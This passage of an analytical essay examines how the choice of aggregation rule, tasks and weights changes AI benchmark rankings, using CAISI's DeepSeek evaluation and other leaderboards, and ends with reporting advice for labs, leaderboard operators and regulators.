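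The headline lag of about eight months comes from matching DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5. CAISI's table has no scores for GPT-5, so readers can't check that match either. But they can compare DeepSeek with Opus 4.6, which came out about two months before the evaluation. DeepSeek's lag is about two months if the two models are level, and longer if DeepSeek is well behind.

### The same scores under eight rules

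The next table applies seven other rules to the nine scores and adds CAISI's ratings for comparison. Ties count as half a win.

| Rule | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus's lead over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mean | 86.6 | 76.9 | 72.1 | 4.8 points |
| Mean with equal domains | 83.1 | 70.7 | 63.1 | 7.7 points |
| Median | 81 | 79 | 74 | 5 points |
| Worst score | 71 | 46 | 32 | 14 points |
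| Mean after min–max rescaling | 100 | 24.7 | 25.7 | −0.9 points |
| Mean win rate | 97% | 28% | 25% | 3 points |
| Bradley–Terry, one match per task | 1,427 | 818 | 800 | 18 rating points |
| CAISI's ratings | 1,260 | 999 | 800 | 199 rating points |

GPT-5.5 comes first under every rule. Opus comes second under all but one, though its lead over DeepSeek varies widely. Opus beats DeepSeek on five tasks and loses on four, so the two are almost level on win rate. Opus leads by only 18 points in Bradley–Terry ratings fitted to task wins (with DeepSeek set at 800), but by 199 in CAISI's ratings, which use the number of items each model solved.

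Some of these rules depend on very little of the data. Each model's median is its score on SWE-bench Verified, and each model's worst score is on CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek moves ahead of Opus under min–max rescaling because of PUMaC 2024, on which the three models scored 95% or 96%. Rescaling turns that one-point difference into 100 for DeepSeek and 0 for Opus. The contest has 55 problems, so one point is about half a problem. Without PUMaC 2024, Opus would lead by 28 to 16.

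CAISI's 199-point gap implies that Opus has about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given item. None of the nine tasks shows a difference that large. The largest is on ARC-AGI-2, where scores of 63% and 46% mean that Opus has twice DeepSeek's odds. The rating could still be right, because average scores understate the difference in odds when a task's items vary in difficulty. Suppose one model solves 90% of a test's easy half and 10% of its hard half. A model with three times the odds on every item would solve 96% and 25%. The overall scores would be 50% and 61%, an odds ratio of only 1.5.

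### When one model dominates another

One model dominates another if it scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. GPT-5.5 dominates both other models. It beats Opus on all nine tasks and DeepSeek on eight, tying with DeepSeek on PUMaC 2024. In a later report, CAISI gives both models 96.4% on that contest, so the tie isn't just a result of rounding to whole percentages.

No set of weights can put a dominated model ahead, so the strongest of the three is the same under any weights, but the size of its lead varies. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek by 14.4 points when tasks count equally and by 20 points when domains count equally.

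DeepSeek also dominates GPT-5.4 mini, the fourth model in CAISI's table, winning six of the eight tasks for which both have scores and tying the other two. One of the ties involves DeepSeek's estimated hacking score. CAISI's ratings put DeepSeek only slightly ahead, at 800 to 749. Its advantage is less complete if price counts too, because it was cheaper on five of the seven tasks for which CAISI compared costs but more expensive on the other two.

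Opus and DeepSeek don't dominate each other, so their order depends on the weights, the tasks and the rule.

### Three tasks decide second place

Opus leads DeepSeek by 17 points on ARC-AGI-2, 16 on PortBench and 14 on CTF-Archive-Diamond. The two models are nearly level on the other six tasks, where DeepSeek averages 87.8 and Opus averages 87.2.

Opus's higher simple mean doesn't depend on any single task. Opus stays between 3.3 and 6 points ahead when any one task is dropped, and it still leads when any two are dropped. Of the 84 ways to drop three tasks, only dropping ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond puts DeepSeek ahead.

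The order by win rate is much less stable. Dropping any one of the five tasks that Opus wins reverses it. Opus wins one of them, GPQA-Diamond, by 91% to 90%, and DeepSeek's score there has a standard error of about two points, so that win could easily be due to chance.

Changing the domain weights has little effect on which model comes second. DeepSeek leads Opus by 2.7 points in mathematics and half a point in science. For DeepSeek to catch Opus overall, mathematics would need about 79% of the weight, with the other four domains sharing the rest equally. Few readers would choose such weights unless they wanted a model only for mathematics.

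An error in DeepSeek's estimated hacking score is also unlikely to change the order. With domains weighted equally, DeepSeek would need about 70% on CTF-Archive-Diamond to tie with Opus overall, which is more than twice its estimated 32% and almost as high as GPT-5.5's score. But if DeepSeek's true score were 42%, Opus's lead would shrink by two points.

### The choice of tasks matters more than the weights

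Recalculating the averages with and without those three tasks separates the effect of task choice from the effect of the weights.

| Lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro | Equal tasks | Equal domains |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, all nine tasks | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.5, six tasks | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Opus 4.6, all nine tasks | 4.8 | 7.7 |
| Opus 4.6, six tasks | −0.7 | 0.6 |

Removing the three tasks cuts GPT-5.5's lead by 10 to 15 points, while switching from equal domains to equal tasks cuts it by less than six. The order of Opus and DeepSeek on the six remaining tasks still depends on the weights. Opus moves back ahead with equal domains because SWE-bench Verified, now the only software task, counts for a third of the total instead of the sixth it gets with equal tasks.

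The choice of tasks also explains why CAISI found a lag of two months, instead of eight, on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report. The report itself, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), places the model slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning and estimates a lag of three to six months. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, the model beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Opus 4.5. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls a lag of three to six months broadly consistent with estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months.

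### The dispute over CAISI's tests

CAISI committed to its suite in advance, so it could not pick the tests on which DeepSeek did badly. Two of the nine benchmarks, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set it used, are not public, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, though a few outside organizations may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 items. CAISI also gave all models the same agent software and token budgets, and checked its installation of DeepSeek by reproducing the developer's result on GPQA-Diamond.

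On the two private tests alone, the averages are 78.5 for GPT-5.5, 61.5 for Opus and 45 for DeepSeek. DeepSeek may do worse on these than on the public tests because its training data included material similar to the public ones. But the private tests may also separate all models more. GPT-5.5 leads Opus by two points on SWE-bench Verified, which is public, and by 18 on PortBench, which is private. Contamination of DeepSeek's training data can't explain that difference.

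Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, attribute the large rating gap to the same three tasks and object to how CAISI handled each one. CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond on DeepSeek, outsiders can't inspect PortBench, and CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard. They point out that since DeepSeek released R1, the gap between open and closed models has stayed between three and seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also uses a form of IRT.

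The recalculation supports the claim that three tasks drive the result, but that doesn't make those tasks a bad choice. All three models score at least 92% on every mathematics contest, so a much stronger model could gain at most eight points on any of them. The three disputed tasks leave the models the most room to differ. Leaving them out would make DeepSeek look closer partly because the remaining tests are too easy to separate the models.

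Brand and Lambert also object to the test setup, and recalculating can't settle that objection. CAISI and Epoch AI run coding tests with simple standard software and a fixed token budget, while developers train their models to work in richer programs such as Claude Code. Brand and Lambert argue that the simpler setup understates what models can do. For example, they say some benchmarks imply that models can't yet port applications to another language, although the software project Bun had been ported from Zig to Rust, with a million lines changed. Better software would probably raise every model's score, and the gap would shrink only if DeepSeek gained more than the others. Brand, who wrote most of the critique, thinks open models are closer to closed ones than Lambert does.

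Sources also differ on whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, in which the American and Chinese trend lines move apart, with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in which the gap stays roughly constant. Both could be right, because the two organizations use different tests, and a gap can keep growing on CAISI's unlimited rating scale while the Artificial Analysis index, which stops at 100, compresses it.

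### GLM-5.2 on two scales

CAISI found in July that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2 overall and the newer Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. These results came from separate IRT fits, and the overall fit used 15 benchmarks. The match with Opus 4.6 does not hold for every skill. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 60% for Opus 4.6 in CAISI's May report. Z.ai had described its model's coding ability as between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's.

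In the July results, GLM-5.2 scores higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro on six of the eight tasks they share, but DeepSeek leads on PortBench and PUMaC 2024, so neither model dominates the other. GLM-5.2's simple mean is 76.8 and DeepSeek's is 75.3. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5% to 10% lower without it. A drop of that size would have put GLM-5.2's mean below DeepSeek's.

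The tests changed between May and July, so the drop from DeepSeek's eight-month lag to GLM-5.2's six-month lag does not show that China was catching up. ARC-AGI-2 is missing from the July results, and CAISI added ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. With each domain weighted equally, removing ARC-AGI-2 alone from the May scores would cut GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek from 20 points to 16.8.

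CAISI soon used its cybersecurity scale again with less data. For *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's rating is based only on ExploitBench, which has 41 items, so its margin of error is wider than those of other models.

That assessment reports both graded scores and full successes. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven. The leaders therefore completed about 1.7 times as many steps as Kimi K3, but six or seven times as many full attacks.

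### A procedure for checking a ranking

The checks applied to CAISI's table work for any leaderboard that publishes its scores by task.

1. Copy the full table and mark every score that is missing, estimated or graded differently from the rest.
2. Check each pair of models for dominance. If one dominates, only the size of its lead remains in question.
3. Change the weights, for example from equal tasks to equal domains. For each close pair, find the weights at which the order reverses and ask whether any likely user would choose them.
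4. Drop each task in turn, then search for the smallest group of tasks whose removal reverses the order.
5. Replace a cardinal rule with an ordinal one, or the other way round. For an average, also try rescaling the scores first.
6. Report the rank correlation between each new order and the published one, and list every pair of models that changed places.

A common rank correlation is Kendall's τ:

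τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The effect of a single swap depends heavily on how many models are on the list. If two neighboring models, such as Opus and DeepSeek, swap places, τ falls to 0.33 in a list of three but only to 0.974 in a list of 13, which has 78 pairs. Readers therefore also need the list of reversals, especially if they are choosing between two models that swapped.

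Noise needs a separate check, such as rank intervals, because an order can survive every change of rule and still be due to luck.

### Two rankings that mostly survived

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran several of these checks on a benchmark of financial research. It gave 13 models 800 questions and access to 247 data tools, and scored each model on nine metrics, including its choice of tools, its efficiency and the quality of its answers. It then converted the nine scores to a common scale and averaged them to get the overall score.

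They recalculated the ranking after dropping each metric in turn, after weighting groups of metrics equally, and after replacing means with medians. Kendall's τ never fell below 0.974, so no version reversed the order of more than one pair of models, and the top three stayed the same. Replacing the AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with DeepSeek V4 Pro changed the ranking slightly more. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 swapped second and third place, and another pair swapped ninth and tenth.

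These checks do not include an ordinal rule, but Cao and colleagues published enough data to try one. Under mean win rate, the top eight models and the bottom two keep their places. The three models in between reverse order, which lowers τ to 0.92. Their original overall scores were close, at 0.585, 0.572 and 0.559.

FinTrace also shows a limit of the dominance test. The last-place model, Qwen-3.5-9B, ranks first on both efficiency metrics because it makes so few tool calls that it wastes none. So no other model dominates it, even though the leader's overall score is nearly twice as high.

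*DashArena* ranks seven AI models and a set of dashboards made by people. The order of these eight competitors was the same under three rules based on wins, and it changed little in most checks on the weights. Weighting every topic equally swapped only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose confidence intervals overlapped. Dropping any one topic moved no competitor more than two places, and τ stayed at 0.857 or above, which means at most two of the 28 pairs of competitors changed order.

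Rankings based on samples of the 120 assignments were closer to the full ranking when the samples were larger. The average τ with the full ranking was 0.81 for samples of 25 assignments and 0.945 for samples of 100. All 300 samples of 100 assignments had the same top three as the full test, but the order in the middle was less certain.

Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were both in that middle group. The judge's preferences did not separate them clearly, but a pass/fail test did. Opus's dashboard loaded and carried out every action in the model's own demonstration without an error for 73% of assignments, compared with 54% for DeepSeek's.

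## How labs and leaderboard operators should choose a rule and report results

Before choosing an aggregation rule, an operator should ask what decision the result will inform. An office that processes invoices and a security team that fears a single disastrous failure could sensibly prefer different models based on the same scores.

### Matching the rule to the decision

A buyer with one kind of work needs an average whose weights match that work, and a pass mark set where an attempt becomes useful. If nine tenths of a buyer's jobs resemble task 1 in the table of models A, B and C, and the rest resemble task 5, A should complete 77% of them and C 80%. The buyer can then turn success rates into money. If someone has to redo every failed job by hand,

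average cost per job = price of an attempt + (1 − p) × cost of redoing a job,

where p is the model's success rate. A model that succeeds 85% of the time at $10 an attempt is a better buy than one that succeeds 80% of the time at $2 only if redoing a job costs more than $160.

Real prices differ by at least this much. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first of 74 on the Intelligence Index but last of 73 on cost, at $26.54 per assignment. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost.

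The main risk for the buyer is that the test items don't resemble its own jobs. A private trial avoids this, but a trial of 100 jobs has a standard error of four or five points, so it can distinguish only models whose scores are far apart. Public scores are still useful for shortlisting models.

A researcher tracking progress needs a measure that keeps its meaning for years. Graded scores on a fixed set of items stay comparable until models approach the maximum, and an ability scale can then link the old test to a harder one. Win rates are unsuitable because they depend on the competing models, which also improve. The spacing of an ability scale depends on an assumed curve, so the researcher should publish the underlying scores as well.

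Changing the judge can make a test's new scores incomparable with its old ones, even if the questions stay the same. DRACO, a set of 100 research assignments, originally used Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, but that model is no longer available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports DRACO scores from a different judge and notes that such a change can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the models. The new scores are therefore enough to rank current models, but anyone plotting a trend would have to regrade the old answers with the new judge.

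A safety team should set a separate limit for each hazard and judge the model by its worst result, because a good record on one hazard doesn't make up for a failure on another. But the worst of many noisy results tends to be too low (the winner's curse in reverse), so adding tests would make the model look less safe.

When a team tests for dangerous abilities, the worst case is the model's best performance, and attackers can try again. OpenAI's September launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results for one attempt and for up to four on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code.

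| | One attempt | Up to four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| Gap in points | 32 | 31 |
| Sol's failure rate divided by Astra's | 3.7 | 39 |

The gap in points hardly changes, but after four attempts almost nothing in the test is out of Astra's reach.

The decision also determines which version of a model to test. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%. Most buyers need the Fable score because they can't get Mythos, while a team assessing what the model could do for an attacker needs the Mythos score.

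A public ranking of general ability serves many users, so no single user's work can determine the weights. A mean on a scale fixed in advance is a reasonable main rule because readers can trace any lead back to the tasks that produced it, though the weights still reflect the operator's opinion of what matters. Reporting a win rate beside the mean shows how much the order depends on a few large gaps. To keep new entries from changing the win rates of old ones, the operator can calculate every win rate against the same reference models. Once most new models beat all the reference models, the operator has to choose a new set.

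### Fixing the rule before the results are known

Model A's developer can truthfully claim first place by win rate, and model C's developer can do the same by average score. If each chooses a rule after seeing the results, a buyer learns little from either claim.

Choosing a rule after seeing the scores also makes luck look like a lead. Two equal models each have an even chance of coming out ahead under any one rule. If a developer could pick from three rules with unrelated results, at least one would favor their model 7 times in 8. Rules applied to the same scores usually agree more often than unrelated rules would, so the real chance is lower, but still above one half.

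Other sciences deal with this through preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. *Reproducibility* (2025) argues that this lets reviewers tell a prediction from an explanation made up afterwards, and notes that AI research venues do not require it. Critics reply that a plan means little when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, because cheap experiments make it easy to try many versions and report the best. It suggests registering a whole set of models, prompts and settings, along with the rule for combining the results.

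A lab that tests versions of its model during training already knows roughly how the final one will do, so a plan published just before launch proves little. A lab is more convincing if it keeps the rule from its previous launch and, after any change, reports results under both the old and new versions. OpenAI (2026) did something similar in its system card for GPT-6 Astra. On 22 September it noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and it added results on the new versions in an appendix.

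As well as the weights, the plan should specify the pass marks, the number of attempts, the effort setting (how long the model may reason), any excluded items and how to treat refusals.

### A finished report on models A, B and C

A full report has seven parts. This example assumes 500 items per task and one attempt at each item. As in the earlier calculation on longer tests, models with similar scores get different results on 12% of a task's items.

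1. Scores for each task, with item counts and standard errors. The errors reflect the choice of items.

| Task | Items | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 81 ± 1.8 | 80 ± 1.8 | 79 ± 1.8 |
| 2 | 500 | 71 ± 2.0 | 70 ± 2.0 | 69 ± 2.1 |
| 3 | 500 | 61 ± 2.2 | 60 ± 2.2 | 59 ± 2.2 |
| 4 | 500 | 51 ± 2.2 | 50 ± 2.2 | 49 ± 2.2 |
| 5 | 500 | 41 ± 2.2 | 40 ± 2.2 | 90 ± 1.3 |

2. The exact rule, weights and pass marks. An item counts as correct if the answer matches the key, with no partial credit. Each task has 20% of the weight, and nobody rescaled the scores. The operator named the mean score as the main result before testing began.

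3. One cardinal and one ordinal summary, side by side.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 61.0 | 60.0 | 69.2 |
| 95% rank interval by mean score | 2–3 | 2–3 | 1 |
| Mean win rate | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| 95% rank interval by win rate | 1–2 | 1–3 | 2–3 |

4. Tiers in place of forced ranks. By mean score, C is alone in the top tier, and A and B share the second. By win rate, all three models share one tier, because any of them could plausibly come second.

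5. The predicted head-to-head win rate beside each rating lead.

| Pair | Rating lead | Predicted share of tasks won | Tasks actually won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 329 | 87% | 5 of 5 |
| A over C | 451 | 93% | 4 of 5 |
| B over C | 122 | 67% | 4 of 5 |

6. Every pair whose order flips. C is ahead of both A and B by mean score and behind both by win rate. C would also fall behind A on mean score if task 5 had less than 3.9% of the weight, and behind B if it had less than 2.0%. No choice of weights can reverse A and B.

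7. Item-level results for download. The file has 7,500 rows, one for each model's attempt at each item, with an anonymous item number and the result.

The rank intervals come from treating the measured gaps as true and calculating how often the order would change on fresh items. A's one-point lead over B in mean score has a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.4, so the two models share a tier. The win rates are less stable, although at 90%, 40% and 20% they look more decisive. A would come first again a little over 80% of the time, and B would finish ahead of C less than 60% of the time.

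With this report, someone choosing between A and C knows to consider how much of their work resembles task 5, and someone choosing between A and B can decide on price.

### What labs and operators publish now

The September launch documents from Anthropic and OpenAI contain some of these parts.

| | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars | None in the headline table, but given in the text for some tests | None in the tables |
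| Attempts per item | Five unless stated, and up to 16 | Stated for SRE-Bench |
| Effort setting | Maximum unless stated | Whichever setting scored highest |
| Pass marks | Explained for several tests | Explained for a few |
| Reasons for choosing tests | Given for some | Given for some |

Anthropic reports both a strict and a partial-credit score for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. Fable 5.1 scored 41.7% under strict scoring and 77.9% with partial credit, so readers can see how much of its work falls short of the pass mark. OpenAI reports only a partial-credit score for its version of the test.

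Where Anthropic does give standard errors, they don't all seem to measure the same thing. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 items, they are 1.6 to 2 points. Fable 5.1 attempted each item 15 times, and treating its 990 attempts as 990 separate items gives

√(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) = 1.6 points.

If the items differ in difficulty, this figure is too small for a claim about similar work in general, because another 66 items might have been easier or harder. For Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 70 items and a similar number of attempts, Anthropic reports errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. It explains that a given model solves two thirds of the items either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the items. More attempts would barely reduce it. Labs and leaderboard operators should therefore state whether each error bar covers new attempts, new items or both.

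OpenAI reports a model's best score at any effort setting. Luck inflates that score somewhat, for the same reason that the best of several private versions on Arena tends to be rated too high.

The two companies also prompted their models differently on FrontierCode, which penalizes unrequested changes. Anthropic found that asking for brevity reduced such changes, but the score it reported for Fable 5.1 came from a run without that instruction. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup and needless test files. It said this instruction resembled part of the model's usual instructions in its Codex software and was not optimized for the test. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 64.5% to 63.6%. Both companies disclosed their prompting, but the difference in prompts could easily account for a lead that small.

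Turn limits can matter even more. On a set of 20 recent software vulnerabilities, OpenAI reports 39.0% for GPT-6 Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a ratio of about seven to one. OpenAI says in a footnote that the test's 300-turn limit lowered Sol's score, and that Sol scored 11.5% when it ran into fewer limits, which would cut the ratio to about 3.4 to one.

Refusals can also lead to missing scores. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. A researcher measuring what the models know would agree with that choice, but a biologist deciding which one to buy would count each refusal as a failure. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI claimed a 5.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work.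 OpenAI noted that Fable's result left out nine assignments that had triggered a fallback model.

Developers also tend to report generous scores for their own models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that developers often use nonstandard prompts and that outside testers often get substantially lower scores.

Leaderboard operators often announce rating leads without converting them to win rates. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra led AA-3D, in which people compare interactive 3D scenes, with 1,318 points to Fable 5.2's 1,271. A reader could miss that a 47-point lead means winning about 57% of comparisons. A week earlier, EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) included more of what readers need. It gave the number of assignments (55) and a 95% interval of 1,246 to 1,297 for Fable.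 Claude Sonnet 5.5's interval ended at 1,232, below the bottom of Fable's, so Fable's lead over it was unlikely to be luck.

### Surveys of reporting practice

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of unreported test details. It covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or maximum output length, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For tests of agents, the plan and the limits of the test were always missing.

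In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside group had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outside groups' results had 16.6% of the basic settings filled in on average, and the developers' results had none. This probably understates what developers disclose, because the data was imported automatically, and the import could easily miss a setting described only in the text of a long document. Anthropic's card, for example, gives attempts and effort settings in prose. But disclosure in that form is of limited use to a reader comparing hundreds of models, who can't search every document by hand.

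Outside checks are also rare. For 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Reuel and colleagues found that scores differed by more than their 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results in which several organizations had used the same metric. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the threshold doesn't account for sampling noise. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty throughout the collection.

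Benchmark designers often leave out uncertainty too. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 papers from 2018 to 2024 that introduced or studied benchmarks. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), summarizing that review, reports that only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and that 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever items were convenient to collect. It adds that a difference reported without these statistics isn't necessarily noise. Practice may have improved since 2024. In a review of 56 medical benchmarks, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2025) found that 30% gave an average and a standard deviation over several runs but didn't formally test the differences between models.

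Testing the same model repeatedly can't show how much results vary between training runs. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) examined 198 model cards, the short descriptions that accompany downloadable models. All were for models that developers had adapted from existing ones. Of these cards, 73% gave test scores, but only three cards reported more than one training run, and none included how often training failed. Someone can use the finished model without this information but can't tell whether the training method works, because the published model may have come from a lucky run.

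### Objections to fuller reports

Many readers want one number, often for good reasons. The policy officials whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said they had little time for technical details and needed clear conclusions. So the team shows the same records in two views. The default view gives a plain-language summary with the main caveat, and a research view lists the settings and the differences between reports. A leaderboard could likewise show the main score and tier on its front page and put the rest a click away. The front page could still report ties, since "tied for second" takes little more space than "second". It is uncertain whether journalists would quote the tie, and Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically studied how people use their two views.

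Operators of private tests can publish item-level data without leaking the questions, a concern for some of them, because the file needs to contain only anonymous item numbers and results. The more serious leaks come from people who hold the items. For example, OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score.

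Publishing item results carries some risk if a developer can submit many versions of a model, because the developer could learn which changes help on which items. An operator can limit submissions or, for each pair of models, publish only the number of items that each solved and the other did not. Those two counts are enough to test the gap between the models. For 74 models, the table would have 2,701 rows. Outsiders could not use it to check for related items, such as those from the same software project, so publishing the full file is better where the risk is small.

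A report with several summaries also gives labs more figures to choose from in their advertising, though they can already calculate whichever summary they like. C's developer would quote the average of 69.2, and A's developer would quote the 90% win rate. If the operator publishes the same summaries for every model, fixes the main one in advance and lists the reversals, a rival or a journalist can quickly answer a selective quotation.

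Evidence on how selectively labs report results is mixed. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra included an Intelligence Index score of 61.2, below the 65.7 of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared tests that labs report with tests they ignore and found no significant difference. Neither finding would reveal whether a lab tries several versions of a model in private and publishes the best.

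*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) describes an audit that outsiders can run on published results to check whether hidden selection, under stated assumptions, could account for a provider's lead. If it could, the published margin is too small to rule out selection as the explanation, but this doesn't prove that the provider tested anything in secret. The audit relies partly on item-level results, which is another reason to publish them.

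No way of summarizing results helps if the tested model differs from the one released. For example, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick to Arena that it had tuned for conversation and that differed substantially from the public model. An operator can correct this by testing the public version and dropping the earlier score.

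## What regulators and government evaluators should require

Governments use AI test results to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, which country is ahead and which system to buy. Each decision depends on an aggregation rule.

A regulator worried about hacking or biological weapons needs a yes-or-no answer, so it has to set a pass mark. Reaching the pass mark on a test of a dangerous ability is bad for the developer because it leads to restrictions.

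Claims about which country leads in AI usually rest on model ratings or on estimates of how many months one country's models lag behind another's. Officials could defend a lag of two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro, depending on which tests they use.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has announced an agreement for CAISI, which is part of NIST, to support AI evaluation for USAi, a federal AI platform run by the government's purchasing agency. When agencies buy, they have to combine quality with price. Many public tenders score price relative to the cheapest bid, so a losing bid can change who wins. Suppose quality counts for 60% and price for 40%, and the price score is 100 × lowest price / bidder's price.

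| Bid | Quality | Price | Total with two bids | Total with three bids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | $10 million | 80 | 64 |
| Y | 70 | $8 million | 82 | 62 |
| Z | 20 | $4 million | – | 52 |

Z comes last, but its low price lowers Y's score more than X's, so X wins the contract. The agency can prevent this by announcing a fixed price scale in advance, such as a set number of points for each $1 million below a ceiling.

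### A line at 50% on a ten-item test

Suppose a regulator restricts any model that solves at least half of a ten-item hacking test. Two models have true success rates of 45% and 55%, so they belong on opposite sides of the line. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least k successes on n items is

Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from k to n,

where p is the success rate and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The weaker model reaches five or more successes 50% of the time and the stronger one 74% of the time. They get the same verdict in half of all cases, and in another 13% the regulator restricts the weaker model and clears the stronger one.

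Near the line, the verdict is therefore weak evidence of which model is more capable. Suppose an official is testing one of the two models and thinks it equally likely to be either. Learning that it had reached five successes would raise the chance that it was the stronger one from 50% to only 60%. A longer test separates them better. With 100 items, the weaker model succeeds on at least half of them 18% of the time and the stronger model 87% of the time. With 1,000 items, the figures are about 0.1% and 99.9%.

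A regulator that worries more about missing a dangerous model than about restricting a harmless one can set the trigger below 50%. The next table shows the trigger needed to catch about 95% of models whose true success rate is exactly 50%, and how often that trigger would restrict a model whose true rate is 30%.

| Items | Successes that trigger restrictions | Model at 50% restricted | Model at 30% restricted |
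|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 100 | 42 | 96% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 474 | 95% | almost never |

The results are still noisy with the margin. It makes one kind of mistake rarer but the other more common, and with only ten items that increase is very large.

The margin also has to cover more than sampling error. A weak test setup can hide more ability than luck does. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on recent software vulnerabilities doubled when it hit turn limits less often. Ability can also rise quickly after the test. If a model's success rate on each step of a 32-step attack rises from 90% to 98%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 3% to 52%. The regulator should therefore also collect the average number of steps completed. The average also helps in judging present danger, because a skilled person could finish an attack that the model left at step 30.

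### What the official texts ask for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarizes AI 800-3, published in February. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers general-purpose AI models, and its safety chapter applies to the most advanced ones.

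The UK's AI Security Institute has published its approach to drawing out a model's best performance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, refers outside evaluators to that approach for details and builds on NIST's draft. The network's ten members include the UK, the US and the EU.

| Text | Uncertainty | Aggregation | Disclosure |
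|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 (draft) | Variation from repeated answers and from the choice of items | Average performance, or the best or worst case when stakes are high | Consider giving item-level results as well as totals; transcripts are an emerging practice |
| AI 800-3 | Different error bars for the test itself and for similar questions | A statistical model of the answers on a benchmark | The model used and its assumptions |
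| EU Code | Sample size, significance and statistical power, listed as examples of rigor | No set method | All relevant results, the scoring method and at least five random samples per test, sent to the regulator |
| International Network | Standard errors or intervals | Document how attempts combine into a score; use worst-case statistics for risk | Keep full logs and settings |

NIST's guidance is voluntary, the network's advice has no legal force, and the UK institute has no regulation to enforce. The EU's Code is also voluntary, but the AI Act is law. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories.

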